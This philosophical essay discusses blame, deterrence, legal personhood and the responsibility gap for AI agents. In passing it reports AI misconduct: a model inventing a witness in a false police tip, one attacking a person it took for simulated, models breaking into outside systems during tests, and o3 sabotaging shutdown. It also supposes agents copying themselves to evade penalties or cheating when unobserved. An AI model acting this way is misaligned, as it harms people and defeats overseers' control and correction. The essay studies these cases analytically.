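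Some philosophers connect blame with guilt. Gogoshin cites Miranda Fricker's view that the point of blame is to inspire remorse, a painful awareness of the wrong one has done. An agent that can't feel remorse can never respond to blame this way. People do blame tyrants who will never repent, but someone who thinks blame requires a capacity for guilt can reply that these tyrants are capable of remorse even if they never feel it.

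Whether an agent must have feelings to deserve blame probably depends on what deserving blame means. If it means deserving to feel bad about what one did, then nothing without feelings can deserve blame. If it means only that the agent saw a good reason and disregarded it, the case for requiring consciousness is much weaker. But blame in this second sense leaves out much of what the pedestrian feels toward the taxi, and is close to an engineer's diagnosis.

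### Blame for its effects

Altehenger and Menges ask whether blaming AI systems could do any good, setting aside whether the systems deserve it. They consider only systems that meet List's condition of intentional agency. Their first premise is that blame serves several valuable functions among people. Their second is that if blame would still serve enough of these functions when directed at a new kind of target, we have some reason to direct it there, though other reasons may outweigh this one.

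They don't count retribution among the benefits, because they deny that a wrongdoer's suffering is good in itself, and because they doubt that blame can make an AI system suffer. Several other benefits are left, which they illustrate with a self-driving car that puts getting its customers home quickly before the safety of pedestrians:

| What blame does | How this could work with such a car |
|---|---|
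| Changes behavior | The car, or an engineer, treats complaints as feedback |
| Starts a conversation about right and wrong | People discuss the car's priorities with each other, even if it can't join in |
| Protests | Pedestrians put on record that their safety matters |
| Signals commitments | Onlookers learn who cares about pedestrians |
| Adjusts relationships | Customers stop relying on the car |

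Only the first of these benefits requires the car to change. For conversation and protest, Altehenger and Menges note that people still condemn American slaveholders, who are long dead and can't answer or reform. They also argue that blaming an AI system would be less unfair than blaming an innocent person. Blaming an innocent person is wrong largely because blame hurts, and it probably doesn't hurt a car. Véliz thinks the taxi's lack of feeling makes it an unfitting target, but that lack of feeling also removes a major objection to blaming it anyway.

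They take seriously the worry that people who are busy blaming the taxi may forget about the company. They reply that we should sometimes blame only the company, that sometimes no human is at fault, and that sometimes the culprit is out of reach while the victim needs support right away. The last reply is not very persuasive. A friend who rushes to the pedestrian's side can show solidarity without blaming the car, by saying that this should never have happened and that someone at the company must answer for it.

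The comparison with slaveholders also has a problem. Condemning them teaches us something because they were responsible for what they did. People could shake their fists at a hurricane to show concern for its victims, but few would conclude that there is a reason to blame hurricanes. Altehenger and Menges can answer that the car, unlike a hurricane, has objectionable priorities. But the developer chose those priorities or failed to check them, so the pedestrians can direct the same protest at the developer.

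Signaling may even stop working if people use blame as a tool. Altehenger and Menges explain that blame carries information about a person's values because it is often nearly automatic and therefore hard to fake. Someone who decides to blame a car for the benefits is faking it, at least at first. One of their examples about relationships is a staff-scheduling program that starts hunting for bargains instead. Its users stop trusting it and order another. Their response is sensible, but it looks more like Strawson's objective attitude than resentment. Altehenger and Menges's conclusion is easiest to accept for the responses that least resemble ordinary blame.

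In Philadelphia, people protested without blaming the model. According to Fortune, the police reminded the public that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and criticized Anthropic. It is hard to see what criticizing Claude Haiku 4.5 too would have added. Altehenger and Menges could accept this, since they claim only that there is some reason to blame such systems, and here a company could answer the criticism.

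### Asking the machine to answer

The philosopher Daniel Tigard argues that there is no responsibility gap. As Gogoshin summarizes him, our ways of holding each other responsible are already varied and flexible, and some of them can extend to machines. We may hold someone responsible by taking an act to reflect her character, by asking for her reasons, or by demanding that she make amends. A machine that can't suffer might still give reasons. Tigard therefore recommends "technologically answerable" systems, which could explain their behavior to users.

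Tigard's premises are plausible, but they support a weaker conclusion than the one he seems to draw. The pedestrian may learn why the taxi didn't brake and still wonder whether anyone deserves blame. Widening the meaning of "responsible" lets us call the taxi responsible in one sense, but a gap remains over who, if anyone, deserves blame.

A machine's answers may also be unreliable. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the target was a real person, they found many clearly invalid justifications, all of which supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. If Claude Haiku 4.5 explained why it invented a witness, that explanation could also be invented. People also make up reasons after the fact, as Gogoshin notes, and we still want explanations from them. But when a person explains herself and promises to do better, others can hold her to what she said. An apology from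 one copy of a model probably doesn't commit the next copy to anything.

### Doing without blame

Gogoshin accepts that AI creates responsibility gaps but thinks they are no great loss. On this view, our responsibility practices matter for their results: less wrongdoing, repair of the damage, and better cooperation. Blame often works against these results, because it can weaken people's motivation to do right or teach them to avoid blame instead of harm. Other methods can also achieve the same results. If all this is true, working hard to preserve blame for the age of AI would be a mistake.

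Gogoshin's main example comes from the philosopher Bruce Waller. According to Waller, managers in Toyota's early days fired workers for mistakes on the assembly line, so workers hid them, and the cars became notorious for their defects. Later, the company treated the discovery of a mistake as a contribution and looked for the causes in the whole system, and the quality of its cars improved greatly. Waller describes a similar change in air traffic control, where errors fell sharply. Gogoshin proposes that everyone with a legitimate stake in an AI system should agree to its use beforehand, knowing what it does and how often and how badly it fails. They can then treat its errors as information.

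This evidence concerns people who hide mistakes because they are afraid. It gives a taxi company good reason not to shame its engineers, but little reason not to blame the taxi. Toyota's managers and workers also both wanted to build good cars, and the example leaves out anyone like the pedestrian, who never agreed to the taxi's error rate and gains nothing from the lessons of his injury. A company that neglected its testing might use the claim that blame is counterproductive as an excuse. Gogoshin admits that the proposal is an ideal that would require drastic changes, and presents it mainly to start a discussion of alternatives.

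Gogoshin also notices an apparent contradiction. People fear AI systems because nobody can predict or explain their behavior, yet they also complain that programming, not moral reasons, determines it. Gogoshin suggests that both complaints come from the belief that AI can't reason about morality for itself. This seems right. If the taxi braked because it understood what a collision does to a human body, few people would mind that its weights determined the braking, or that it sometimes stopped unexpectedly.

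When blame aims at results, determinism mostly helps, because feedback can improve an agent only if it affects what the agent does later. Altehenger and Menges expect machines to learn from blame more reliably than people, since a machine that has learned its lesson won't suffer from weakness of will. Mythos 5 gives a reason to doubt this, because its answers were often correct while its conduct stayed the same, and from outside that looks just like weakness of will. Unpredictability makes people want to blame the machine, because it seems to excuse everyone else, but it also makes it hard to tell whether the machine has learned anything.

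Bot Mutiny reports that after the false tip and similar incidents, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. Toyota's response was similar, and Anthropic could take this step without anyone resenting Claude Haiku 4.5. But neither the police nor the pedestrian had agreed to take part in an experiment.

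## Punishing and deterring an AI agent

A court that wants to act against the taxi itself could take money from the account that pays for its electricity, keep it off the road for a year, or order the company to retrain the taxi's software. Whether any of these makes sense for a deterministic machine depends on what the court hopes to achieve.

### Four purposes of a sanction

Retribution means imposing a penalty because a wrongdoer deserves it. For example, someone wants retribution if they think a murderer should serve his full sentence even if he will never reoffend and nobody else will hear about it. Retribution against the taxi makes sense only if the taxi deserves blame and a penalty can be bad for it. Incompatibilists think a deterministic agent can't deserve blame, so they will reject retribution against one.

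Deterrence means making an offense less likely by threatening a penalty. The threat may work on the offender or on others who hear about it. Incapacitation means taking away the ability to offend, as when a city impounds a taxi with a faulty camera. Incapacitation works on a deterministic agent because it doesn't depend on what the agent understands or wants. Anthropic incapacitated its models in this sense when it cut off their live internet access during internal tests. Reform means changing the offender so that it no longer tends to offend.

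In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) think sanctions on AI agents could serve all four purposes, and that reform may be the most important. They describe the retributive purpose as satisfying a human psychological need for justice. That isn't retribution in the strict sense, because a penalty could comfort the pedestrian just as much if the taxi didn't deserve it.

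### Why a threat needs determined behavior

A threat can deter an AI agent whose behavior is deterministic, because the threat can be one of the things that determine that behavior. Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *Hard AI Crime*, give the example of a trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts. Suppose such an agent reads that regulators confiscate the funds of any agent they catch placing fake orders. The agent processes that sentence with the same arithmetic as the rest of its input. If it would have placed fake orders without the sentence but places genuine ones with it, the threat worked, even though both runs were deterministic.

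Randomness, by contrast, hinders deterrence. If a quantum device decided whether the agent placed fake orders, and nothing the agent read changed the odds, no threat could change how often it placed them. Determinism alone isn't enough for deterrence, since a falling rock is deterministic and can't be deterred. The agent also has to register the threat, and the penalty has to interfere with something it is trying to achieve.

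Unpredictability is less of a problem for deterrence, because a legislator only needs to make offenses rarer, not to know which agent would have committed one. Engineers could measure the effect by running 10,000 trading tasks twice with the same seeds, once with the threat of punishment and once without, and comparing the number of fake orders.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that any system that pursues a goal adjusts to obstacles, even though some people object that AI agents are "just software" and that code determines their outputs mechanically. When a software library is missing, an agent looks for another way to finish its task, and when a computer is slow, it may move the work to a faster one. Even *E. coli* bacteria move toward nutrients and away from toxins. The paper infers that a legal penalty will work like any other obstacle if the agent learns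 about the penalty and it interferes with the agent's goal. This seems right in principle, although an agent that avoids a slow computer may still fail to account for a lawsuit that might arrive in two years.

Nerantzi and Sartor conclude that an AI agent can be a fit target for deterrence without being one for blame. They call it a *machina economica*, after *homo economicus*, the self-interested person of economic theory, because it counts a criminal sanction as a reason against an action. Researchers on a project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law take a similar view, comparing AI agents to children, who may break the law intentionally without being culpable. But engineers can prepare an AI agent, for instance by building in an "AI deterrence formula". The researchers would punish only people who fail to install such a mechanism or who carelessly delegate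 to an agent.

If engineers can make an agent weigh penalties, however, they may also be able to make it refuse to commit the offense at all. Refusal is clearly better for serious crimes, because an agent that weighs penalties could still defraud pensioners if the expected gain outweighed the expected penalty. Weighing penalties is more suitable for minor matters, such as whether a delivery agent should accept a late fee to avoid a dangerous road.

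### When a penalty is large enough

Let *G* be what an agent gains from an offense, *p* the chance that someone detects and penalizes it, and *D* the loss it then bears. If the agent cares only about its average result and keeps the gain either way, the penalty deters it when

*p* × *D* > *G*

Suppose the trading agent would earn $10,000 by placing fake orders, and the penalty is $30,000. If it has a 50% chance of being caught, its expected loss is 0.5 × $30,000 = $15,000. This is more than it would gain, so it trades honestly.

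Now suppose the agent can copy itself and move most of its money to the copy before anyone catches it. It doesn't care which of them keeps the money, as long as one of them can go on trading. The penalty falls on the original, and together they escape nine tenths of the loss. The expected loss is now only 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the offense pays. The table compares this with other ways in which the threat can fail:

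| Situation | Chance of a penalty | Loss the agent bears | Expected loss | Does it exceed the gain of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent bears the whole penalty | 50 percent | 30 | 15 | Yes |
| It hides half of the evidence trail, halving the risk | 25 percent | 30 | 7.5 | No |
| It has only 12 to lose | 50 percent | 12 | 6 | No |
| It escapes nine tenths of the loss by copying itself | 50 percent | 3 | 1.5 | No |
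| It escapes nine tenths, but detection is certain | 100 percent | 3 | 3 | No |

At even odds, the penalty does not deter an agent that can escape more than a third of it. To deter an agent that escapes nine tenths, a court would have to set the penalty above 200, which the agent might be unable to pay.

An agent acts on its own estimates of these numbers, which may be wrong. Claude Mythos 5 treated the stranger it attacked as a simulated character. An agent that believes it is in a simulation may also believe that the penalty is simulated, in which case even an enormous fine would not deter it.

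### Which agent should bear the loss?

Deterrence only works if the penalty reaches whatever is making the decision. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as one AI agent, which philosophers call individuation. The agent could be a model, a running copy of it, or a whole system of copies. Human agents are easy to individuate because each person has one body and can't leave it to avoid a fine.

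Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of identifying which AI agent to punish with a story set in 2030. A man's phone offers to improve his slow internet connection, and he taps "Yes". An agent based on Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's models and sends out small, cheap models to examine nearby networks. Three months later, two FBI agents tell him that his home network has been using a defense contractor's connection without permission. By then the small models no longer exist, and nobody can say who was running the agent that approved the setup, or even how many agents there were.

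They propose that sanctions should follow goals, and explain why with the twins Anna and Betty. People blame Anna whenever either twin does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so a court has to tell them apart. But if the twins are equally happy whichever of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty all her money, and a court can deter them only by punishing both. The copying trader is like this second pair.

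*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a dilemma in punishing an AI agent. If a court punishes one running copy of a model, the user can open a new chat and commit the same crime again, but punishing the whole model also punishes millions of "innocent" copies that were helping people with their homework.

The second half of the dilemma is very serious if the sanction is meant as retribution, because nobody deserves a penalty for another's act. It matters much less if the purpose is incapacitation. When a carmaker recalls a model with defective brakes, it includes thousands of cars that have always stopped on time, because they have the same defect. Likewise, an innocent copy of a language model may have behaved well only because nobody gave it the input that made the other copy misbehave. A ban on the whole model would mainly harm its users, who might lose a useful tool because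 of one rare failure.

Whether a penalty on one copy matters to the others also depends on what the model's goals are about. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Palisade Research that tested whether language models would resist shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When researchers added to the prompt that the computer held the model's only copy and that it would never run again after the shutdown, resistance increased in every model that had already shown it. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that at least some models care about their copies out of self-interest. The models may also just have been acting out a more dramatic prompt, without any settled view about copies.

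### Thin identity, thick identity and the A-corp

Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity from thick identity. Thin identity connects each of an AI's acts to a human who can be held responsible for it. Thick identity sorts AIs into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty can be applied to the unit that made the decision.

They think thin identity is necessary but not enough. Suppose the law could hold only Walmart liable when one of its employees murdered someone. Walmart can sometimes prevent such a crime by choosing and supervising its staff well, but the employee knows his own plans and can choose not to commit it. Likewise, a careful user may be unable to check every step her agent takes. The comparison is fair but limited, because an AI agent's developer can come close to rewriting the agent's character and running it through a million test shifts, which Walmart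 can't do with its employees.

One proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AIs run. It could hold property, sign contracts and go to court. Its owners would have to identify themselves publicly. An AI manager would hold a secret digital key, and the law would treat any act signed with it as the A-corp's act. The manager could also issue limited permissions, such as allowing one copy of the AI to spend up to $100 and another only to read network settings. After an accident, investigators could trace the signatures back to the A-corp and its owners.

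This clearly helps with thin identity. The argument about thick identity is more ambitious, because it claims that nobody would have to look inside the AIs to find out which share goals. AIs need money and computing power to achieve anything, and an A-corp would hold both. A manager booking a flight to Istanbul would therefore not give full control to a copy told to book one to Copenhagen. It might let the copy compare the prices of rides to the airport, and extend the copy's permissions later. Managers that shared control carelessly would lose the money, and their A-corps would go out of business. The surviving A-corps would tend to act as coherent agents with something to lose.

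An A-corp would make the trading agent's trick harder. The agent could still copy itself, but the money would stay in the A-corp's name, so the penalty would again cost 30. If the agent moved the money to a second A-corp, a court might reverse the transfer, as courts already do when debtors hide assets from creditors. An A-corp with only 12 in its account would still have too little to lose. Arbel and colleagues favor limited liability, under which owners normally lose no more than their investment, but courts could make owners pay personally if they had given an A-corp too little money. Leibo and colleagues suggest requiring registered capital or insurance. They point to Roman law, which let a slave owner set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for a slave to do business with and capped the owner's liability at the fund's value.

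The weak point is that an AI manager may not care much about the future. An agent that books flights may finish its work in ten minutes, and it has no obvious reason to care whether its A-corp loses a lawsuit two years later. Competition might eventually favor managers that do care, but only by letting badly run A-corps fail, and those failures harm people. The pedestrian hit by a taxi had no say in which A-corp ran it. This is one reason Arbel and colleagues want the law eventually to require AIs that act in public to register.

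Krook accepts that an A-corp would make a group of agents accountable and that fines could bankrupt it, but he thinks the proposal still has gaps and that the law must also consider users' liability. He adds that punishing AIs is futile because, like psychopaths, they feel no guilt. Lack of guilt rules out remorse but not deterrence, since a shoplifter who feels no shame may still avoid a shop with good cameras.

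### Making an AI a legal person

An A-corp is one form of legal personhood, which means having rights or duties of one's own under the law. Leibo and colleagues regard personhood as a bundle of obligations that a community assigns for practical reasons and can assign separately. An AI agent could be subject to sanctions without getting a vote, just as a company can owe taxes without being able to marry. Many people find it absurd to extend personhood to software, and Leibo and colleagues attribute this reaction to treating personhood as a single package that belongs to beings of a certain kind.

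Leibo and his co-authors take their main example from maritime law. Ships can do enormous damage, and their owners may be far away or hidden behind several companies. A court can therefore arrest the ship itself and, if nobody pays the claim, order its sale. Leibo and his co-authors imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it harmed someone, a court could seize its funds or "arrest" its software.

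Unlike a ship, an AI agent may be able to copy itself, so seizing one copy may achieve little. Leibo and colleagues recognize this problem, and compare an agent that escapes under a new identity to a "phoenix company", which closes to avoid its debts and reopens under another name. They suggest recording which agent created which and keeping new agents on probation, and they discuss penalties that would also affect supervisors or other members of the same organization. The comparison with ships is also limited because arresting a ship usually puts pressure on an owner who wants it back. Arresting an AI agent that has no owner can stop it, but will deter other agents only if they respond to the threat themselves.

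Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists in October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). The risk is greatest when a human could have prevented the harm. A company could put its riskiest agents into A-corps with little money, then blame the A-corps when someone is harmed. Public ownership records would make this harder, but limited liability would still tempt companies to do it. This concern is weaker when an agent's owner has died, because there may be no human responsibility left to obscure.

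Other proposals avoid personhood. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, would register AI agents as legal objects, each connected to at least one identified legal person. Agents would then have thin identity without thick identity, so every sanction would fall on a person or a company. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* finds a coherent case for criminally punishing the AI itself, since this could deter others and express condemnation. But it concludes that the drawbacks and the radical legal changes required outweigh these benefits, and recommends modest changes to the criminal law for people, perhaps with broader civil liability. For now, it seems better to try the modest changes first. As Kolt (2026) points out in *Superintelligence and Law*, agents already comply with the law or break it, whatever their legal status, but most still have an identifiable company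 behind them.

### Do sanctions change what language models do?

There is little direct evidence on whether penalties deter AI agents. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which visitors can change the legal consequences of an act and see how real language models respond. The simulation is a useful demonstration, but a model that picks the option with the lighter penalty in a game about penalties might still ignore a penalty during a long task.

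Some users believe that threats improve a model's answers. *Prompting Science Report 3* (Meincke et al., 2025) tested this by adding threats or offers of tips to difficult exam questions. In general, neither had a significant effect on the scores. This result is little evidence about deterrence, because a threat can't make a model give an answer it doesn't know. To test deterrence, researchers have to threaten an agent with punishment for doing something it could easily refrain from doing.

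*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) found that sanctions in a simulated town did not change the sanctioned agents' later behavior. However, all the agents used models from one family, and the main offender's prompt had instigated its crimes. A better test would use several models and give the agents ordinary goals they could achieve honestly or by cheating. Researchers could then vary the penalty and the chance of detection, keep the seeds and other inputs the same, and see whether cheating falls when the expected loss exceeds the gain. They should also test a plain instruction not to cheat. A similar instruction usually stopped Mythos 5, and if instructions generally work better than penalties, there may be little reason to build a system of fines for AI agents.

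### Is retraining a sanction or a repair?

In reinforcement learning, a program uses scores to calculate how to change a model's weights, so that acts that score badly become less likely. This can look like reward and punishment, but a low score doesn't take anything away from the model. A developer will also retrain a model that has done nothing wrong if tests show that it probably would, much as a mechanic replaces worn brakes before they fail.

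Retraining could still set back an agent with goals of its own. An agent that wants to win every trade will win fewer if its developer trains it to be cautious, so the prospect of retraining might deter it from cheating. That prospect might also give the agent a reason to cheat only when nobody is watching. Retraining therefore works as a sanction only if the agent anticipates it and would rather avoid it; otherwise, it only repairs the agent's behavior.

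Of the purposes of punishment, retraining best serves reform, but correcting the offense itself may not be enough. Arbel and colleagues compare a model in training to a puppy that is scolded for urinating in the living room and concludes that the bedroom is fine. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found something similar in experiments on older Claude models. Training a model on cases like those in a test of misbehavior improved its score on that test, but not on separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Models also improved after training on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

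These results suggest that if a developer responds to the false tip in Philadelphia by training Claude Haiku 4.5 not to fill in police forms, the model might invent witnesses elsewhere. Teaching it why false reports harm people might generalize better. This would also look more like education than punishment, and the developer could start before an offense occurred.

Retraining a human offender's character would be terrible. People who excuse Sweet Sally, the kind woman whom psychologists gave a murderer's values, would hardly approve of replacing a murderer's values with her original ones while he slept. This objection doesn't apply to an AI agent if it has no experiences and no interest in keeping its values. But then retraining it can't give the pedestrian retribution, because the agent doesn't suffer.

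### The retribution gap

The taxi company can pay the pedestrian's hospital bill, impound the taxi and retrain its software. He may still feel that somebody should be punished. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, describes a mismatch between the human desire for retribution and the lack of anyone who fits it. His argument has four main premises:

1. When people suffer harm, they look for a culpable wrongdoer who deserves punishment.
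2. Many legal and moral philosophers think this attitude is correct.
3. As robots become more common, they will probably cause more and more harm.
4. The robots are unlikely to meet the conditions for retributive blame.

People will therefore want to punish someone who deserves it, but won't find anyone. Danaher thinks this gap is much harder to close than a gap in liability. An insurer can pay for an injury it didn't cause, but it can't be punished in a robot's place.

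People angry about harm an AI agent caused may take it out on the machines. After a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, reports described people near Phoenix throwing rocks at self-driving vans and slashing their tires, apparently in retaliation. They may also want to make an example of an employee who did nothing wrong, which would be worse. The stakes are higher still in war. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses the objection that armies should not use autonomous weapons at all, because if one killed unlawfully, there might be no appropriate target for punishment. The philosopher Robert Sparrow developed this objection most fully in a 2007 paper.

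A court could punish the taxi publicly to satisfy the pedestrian, but this would probably work only if he believed the taxi deserved it, and that belief might lead him to stop asking what the company had done. If he didn't believe it, watching a court sentence a machine might feel like an insult.

The step from wanting retribution to a real moral gap also depends on the second premise, which many people reject. An incompatibilist who believes that human acts are determined will say that no human has ever deserved retribution either, so the gap has always existed. Someone who believes in retribution should first check whether any of the humans involved deserve it. If the company's engineers knew that the taxi often failed to notice people in crosswalks and sent it out anyway, they are a fitting target for the pedestrian's anger.

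## The developer's responsibility for acts nobody foresaw

If the company's engineers knew that its taxis often failed to detect people in crosswalks, they have no excuse. Responsibility is harder to assign if the company tested its taxi in good faith and still didn't foresee the collision. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody is responsible in such a case. His paper gave the responsibility gap its name.

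### Matthias's argument

Matthias begins with machines that don't learn. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, because everybody knows candles can start fires. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user expects that. For more complicated machines, an operating manual lets the operator predict what the machine will do, and responsibility for its normal use then passes to the operator.

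A machine that learns upsets this arrangement. Matthias describes an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually keep waiting times to a minimum. But it could not have predicted this particular wait, because the system had changed its own settings since it went into service. Nor is the wait an ordinary defect, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. The argument runs roughly as follows:

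1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she knows the relevant facts and has enough control over the machine.
2. A learning machine changes the rules it follows while people are using it.
3. So neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control what it does in a particular situation.
4. So neither of them is responsible for what it does.
5. The machine is not responsible either.
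6. So nobody is responsible.

Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap. He sets determinism aside in a footnote because he thinks the practical problem is the same whether or not determinism is true. Even if the elevator were fully deterministic, its manufacturer would still not know who was going to press which button.

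The argument is weaker for most agents built on language models than for the elevator, because their weights usually stay the same after release and the developer can test the same network that will later act. An agent that saves notes between tasks is closer to the elevator, because its past experience affects what it does.

### Sparrow's weapon

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow asks who would be responsible for a war crime committed by an autonomous weapon. He imagines an aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has identified them correctly and has a reason for bombing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome.

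Sparrow argues that if an agent acts autonomously, on ends it has in some sense chosen, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. So the more autonomous a weapon is, the harder it is to blame its programmers or the officer who sent it. Oimann and Tollon explain in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that Sparrow's weapon has enough autonomy to excuse the people behind it but too little to be responsible itself.

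Sparrow also argues that respect for even an enemy requires that someone can be responsible for each death in war, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who that is and the reasons for the killing. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical because nobody can be responsible for the deaths they cause. Requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but Sparrow expects armies to drop the requirement as battles become too fast for human operators.

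One agent's autonomy doesn't seem to excuse everyone else, since a hired killer's own decision doesn't excuse the woman who hired him. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives a closer comparison to the developer, an officer who gives a child a gun. If the child kills civilians, most people would blame the officer rather than the child, even though the officer didn't choose the victims.

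Sparrow's conclusion also narrows his responsibility gap. If it is wrong to send such a weapon into battle, an officer who sends one acts wrongly, and the relatives can blame him at least for sending it.

### Giving up control

People are sometimes responsible for harm they could not prevent at the time. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car during the seizure, but she knew she might have one and chose to drive. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning tracing, because it traces responsibility for a harm back to an earlier decision the person could control.

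The elevator's manufacturer likewise had control over the decision to sell a system that learns. Matthias accepts in another footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators if it didn't properly warn buyers of the dangers. He calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. But the decision to put the taxi on the road may be the most important one to examine in judging whether the taxi company is to blame.

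Tracing works only if the earlier decision was a bad one. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further and holds that people who knowingly take a risk are responsible if the harm occurs. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard had earlier made a similar proposal, which they called a "moral gambit". Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) object to it in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, arguing that a careful tourist who knows he might be mugged is not responsible for being mugged. That example is a little unfair, because the tourist is the victim and the mugger can be blamed. But suppose the driver has had no seizures for ten years, and her doctor has told her that she can safely drive. She still knows that a seizure is possible, yet few people would blame her if she had one. Responsibility depends on whether the risk was reasonable, given its size, the benefits, the available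 precautions and who would bear it.

It also matters whose decision we trace the harm to. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* considers the user the most obvious culprit, whether that is a commander or the occupant of a self-driving car. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke also choose the user, but they argue that a machine has no right to act freely in society, so it must borrow its user's right, and the user keeps the accompanying duty to respect other people. This is plausible for a commander, but the woman who hailed the taxi knew only that cars sometimes hit people and had no way to check the software. The company had test results and could have kept its taxis off the road.

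### What a developer can foresee

Most philosophers accept some version of the knowledge condition, which says that a person deserves blame for a harm only if she knew, or should have known, that her act might lead to it. Lima and Cha (2020), in *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders*, list knowledge, moral agency, causation, freedom and wrongdoing as conditions for blame. They think developers usually meet all of these except perhaps causation and knowledge. Some scholars ask whether a highly autonomous agent's act breaks the causal chain. Lima and Cha treat wrongdoing as given because they discuss only wrongful acts. But a system released with great care can still do something that would be wrong if a person did it, so the developer's own wrongdoing needs separate evidence.

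Matthias's argument depends on how much a person has to know to be responsible. His manufacturer could not predict that the elevator would strand this executive on this day, but it could easily predict that someone would sometimes wait too long. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* makes the same point about self-driving cars. Everybody knows that one could hit a cyclist, even though nobody knows when or where. A driver who runs a red light because she never learned what it means is still responsible, because learning the rules is part of a driver's duty. A developer similarly has a duty to find out how its product can fail.

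A developer may also know that it does not yet know what its model can do. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that models had broken into outside companies' systems during tests. It said it tests a model before release because "we don't yet know what it is capable of" (Fortune, 2026). Kok Tin Gan, the head of a cybersecurity firm, said that if people give an AI a goal and let it decide how to achieve it, "we should not be surprised" when it goes beyond what they intended (quoted by Chan, Associated Press).

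A developer that doesn't know what its agent will do has reason to be cautious. It can test the agent on copies of websites, release it to a few users first, or limit what the agent may do without approval. If it takes none of these precautions, its ignorance is part of what it did wrong, just as a pharmacist who hands a customer an unlabeled bottle can't defend himself by saying he didn't know what was in it.

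A developer can still be responsible for an act nobody could predict if they could have foreseen that kind of act and reasonably guarded against it. The case for saying that nobody is responsible is much stronger when even the kind of act was unforeseeable, and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* accepts that a responsibility gap may then exist. But such a case may be no different from an ordinary accident. Matthias himself describes a technician who steers a Mars rover from Earth, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. He says nobody is responsible and society bears the cost, and he doesn't treat this as a new moral problem. If a rover that learns falls into a kind of hole nobody could have known about, its loss seems no more troubling.

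### Is there a gap at all?

Several philosophers think there is no responsibility gap, or none worth worrying about. According to Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, Peter Königs finds it unclear when such gaps occur and why they would matter morally. Sebastian Köhler compares using an autonomous machine to using a trained dog, and regards the hard cases as accidents. Johannes Himmelreich disputes that commanders lack control over whether autonomous weapons do harm, and argues that being in command can itself make someone responsible.

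Daniel Tigard, who wants to make machines answerable, also denies the gap, but Oimann and Tollon trace his side of the debate to a different idea of responsibility. Some philosophers think a person's knowledge and control determine whether she is responsible, and that people should hold her responsible only if she is. Others, following Strawson, think our practice of holding people responsible comes first. Oimann and Tollon found no author who takes the second view and still believes in the gap. This makes sense, because if the practice determines who is responsible and people do hold developers responsible, there is little room for a gap. But the view has the same weakness when applied to developers as it has with machines, because people might hold a developer responsible out of anger alone.

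Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp believe the real problem is a control gap. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke report that, on this view, society has to tolerate some risk because nobody can reduce it to zero. Suppose people would tolerate one serious collision in ten million taxi rides. If the taxis have one in twenty million rides, a collision is an accident for which nobody is responsible. If they have one in a million, the company lacks adequate control and should not be running them.

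Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that an employee who makes fewer mistakes than his colleagues gets no "moral discount" when he does something wrong. That is true of the employee, but he is a moral agent who could have behaved better. If the taxi isn't a moral agent, only the company can have done wrong, and a low accident rate is good evidence that it did not. That evidence isn't conclusive, because a fleet could be safe on average and still have a dangerous fault that the company knew about and ignored.

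Other proposals make someone answer for the harm without finding them at fault. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for a military robot in advance. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke call this a form of scapegoating. Trystan Goetze argues that developers are so closely connected to their systems that they may have to take responsibility for harm the systems cause, even when they are not to blame. A father whose small child breaks a neighbor's window apologizes and pays for it, even if he was watching her properly. He would seem callous if he only pointed out that he had done nothing wrong. These proposals can give the pedestrian an explanation and an apology, but the responsibility gap remains because they don't show that anyone deserves blame.

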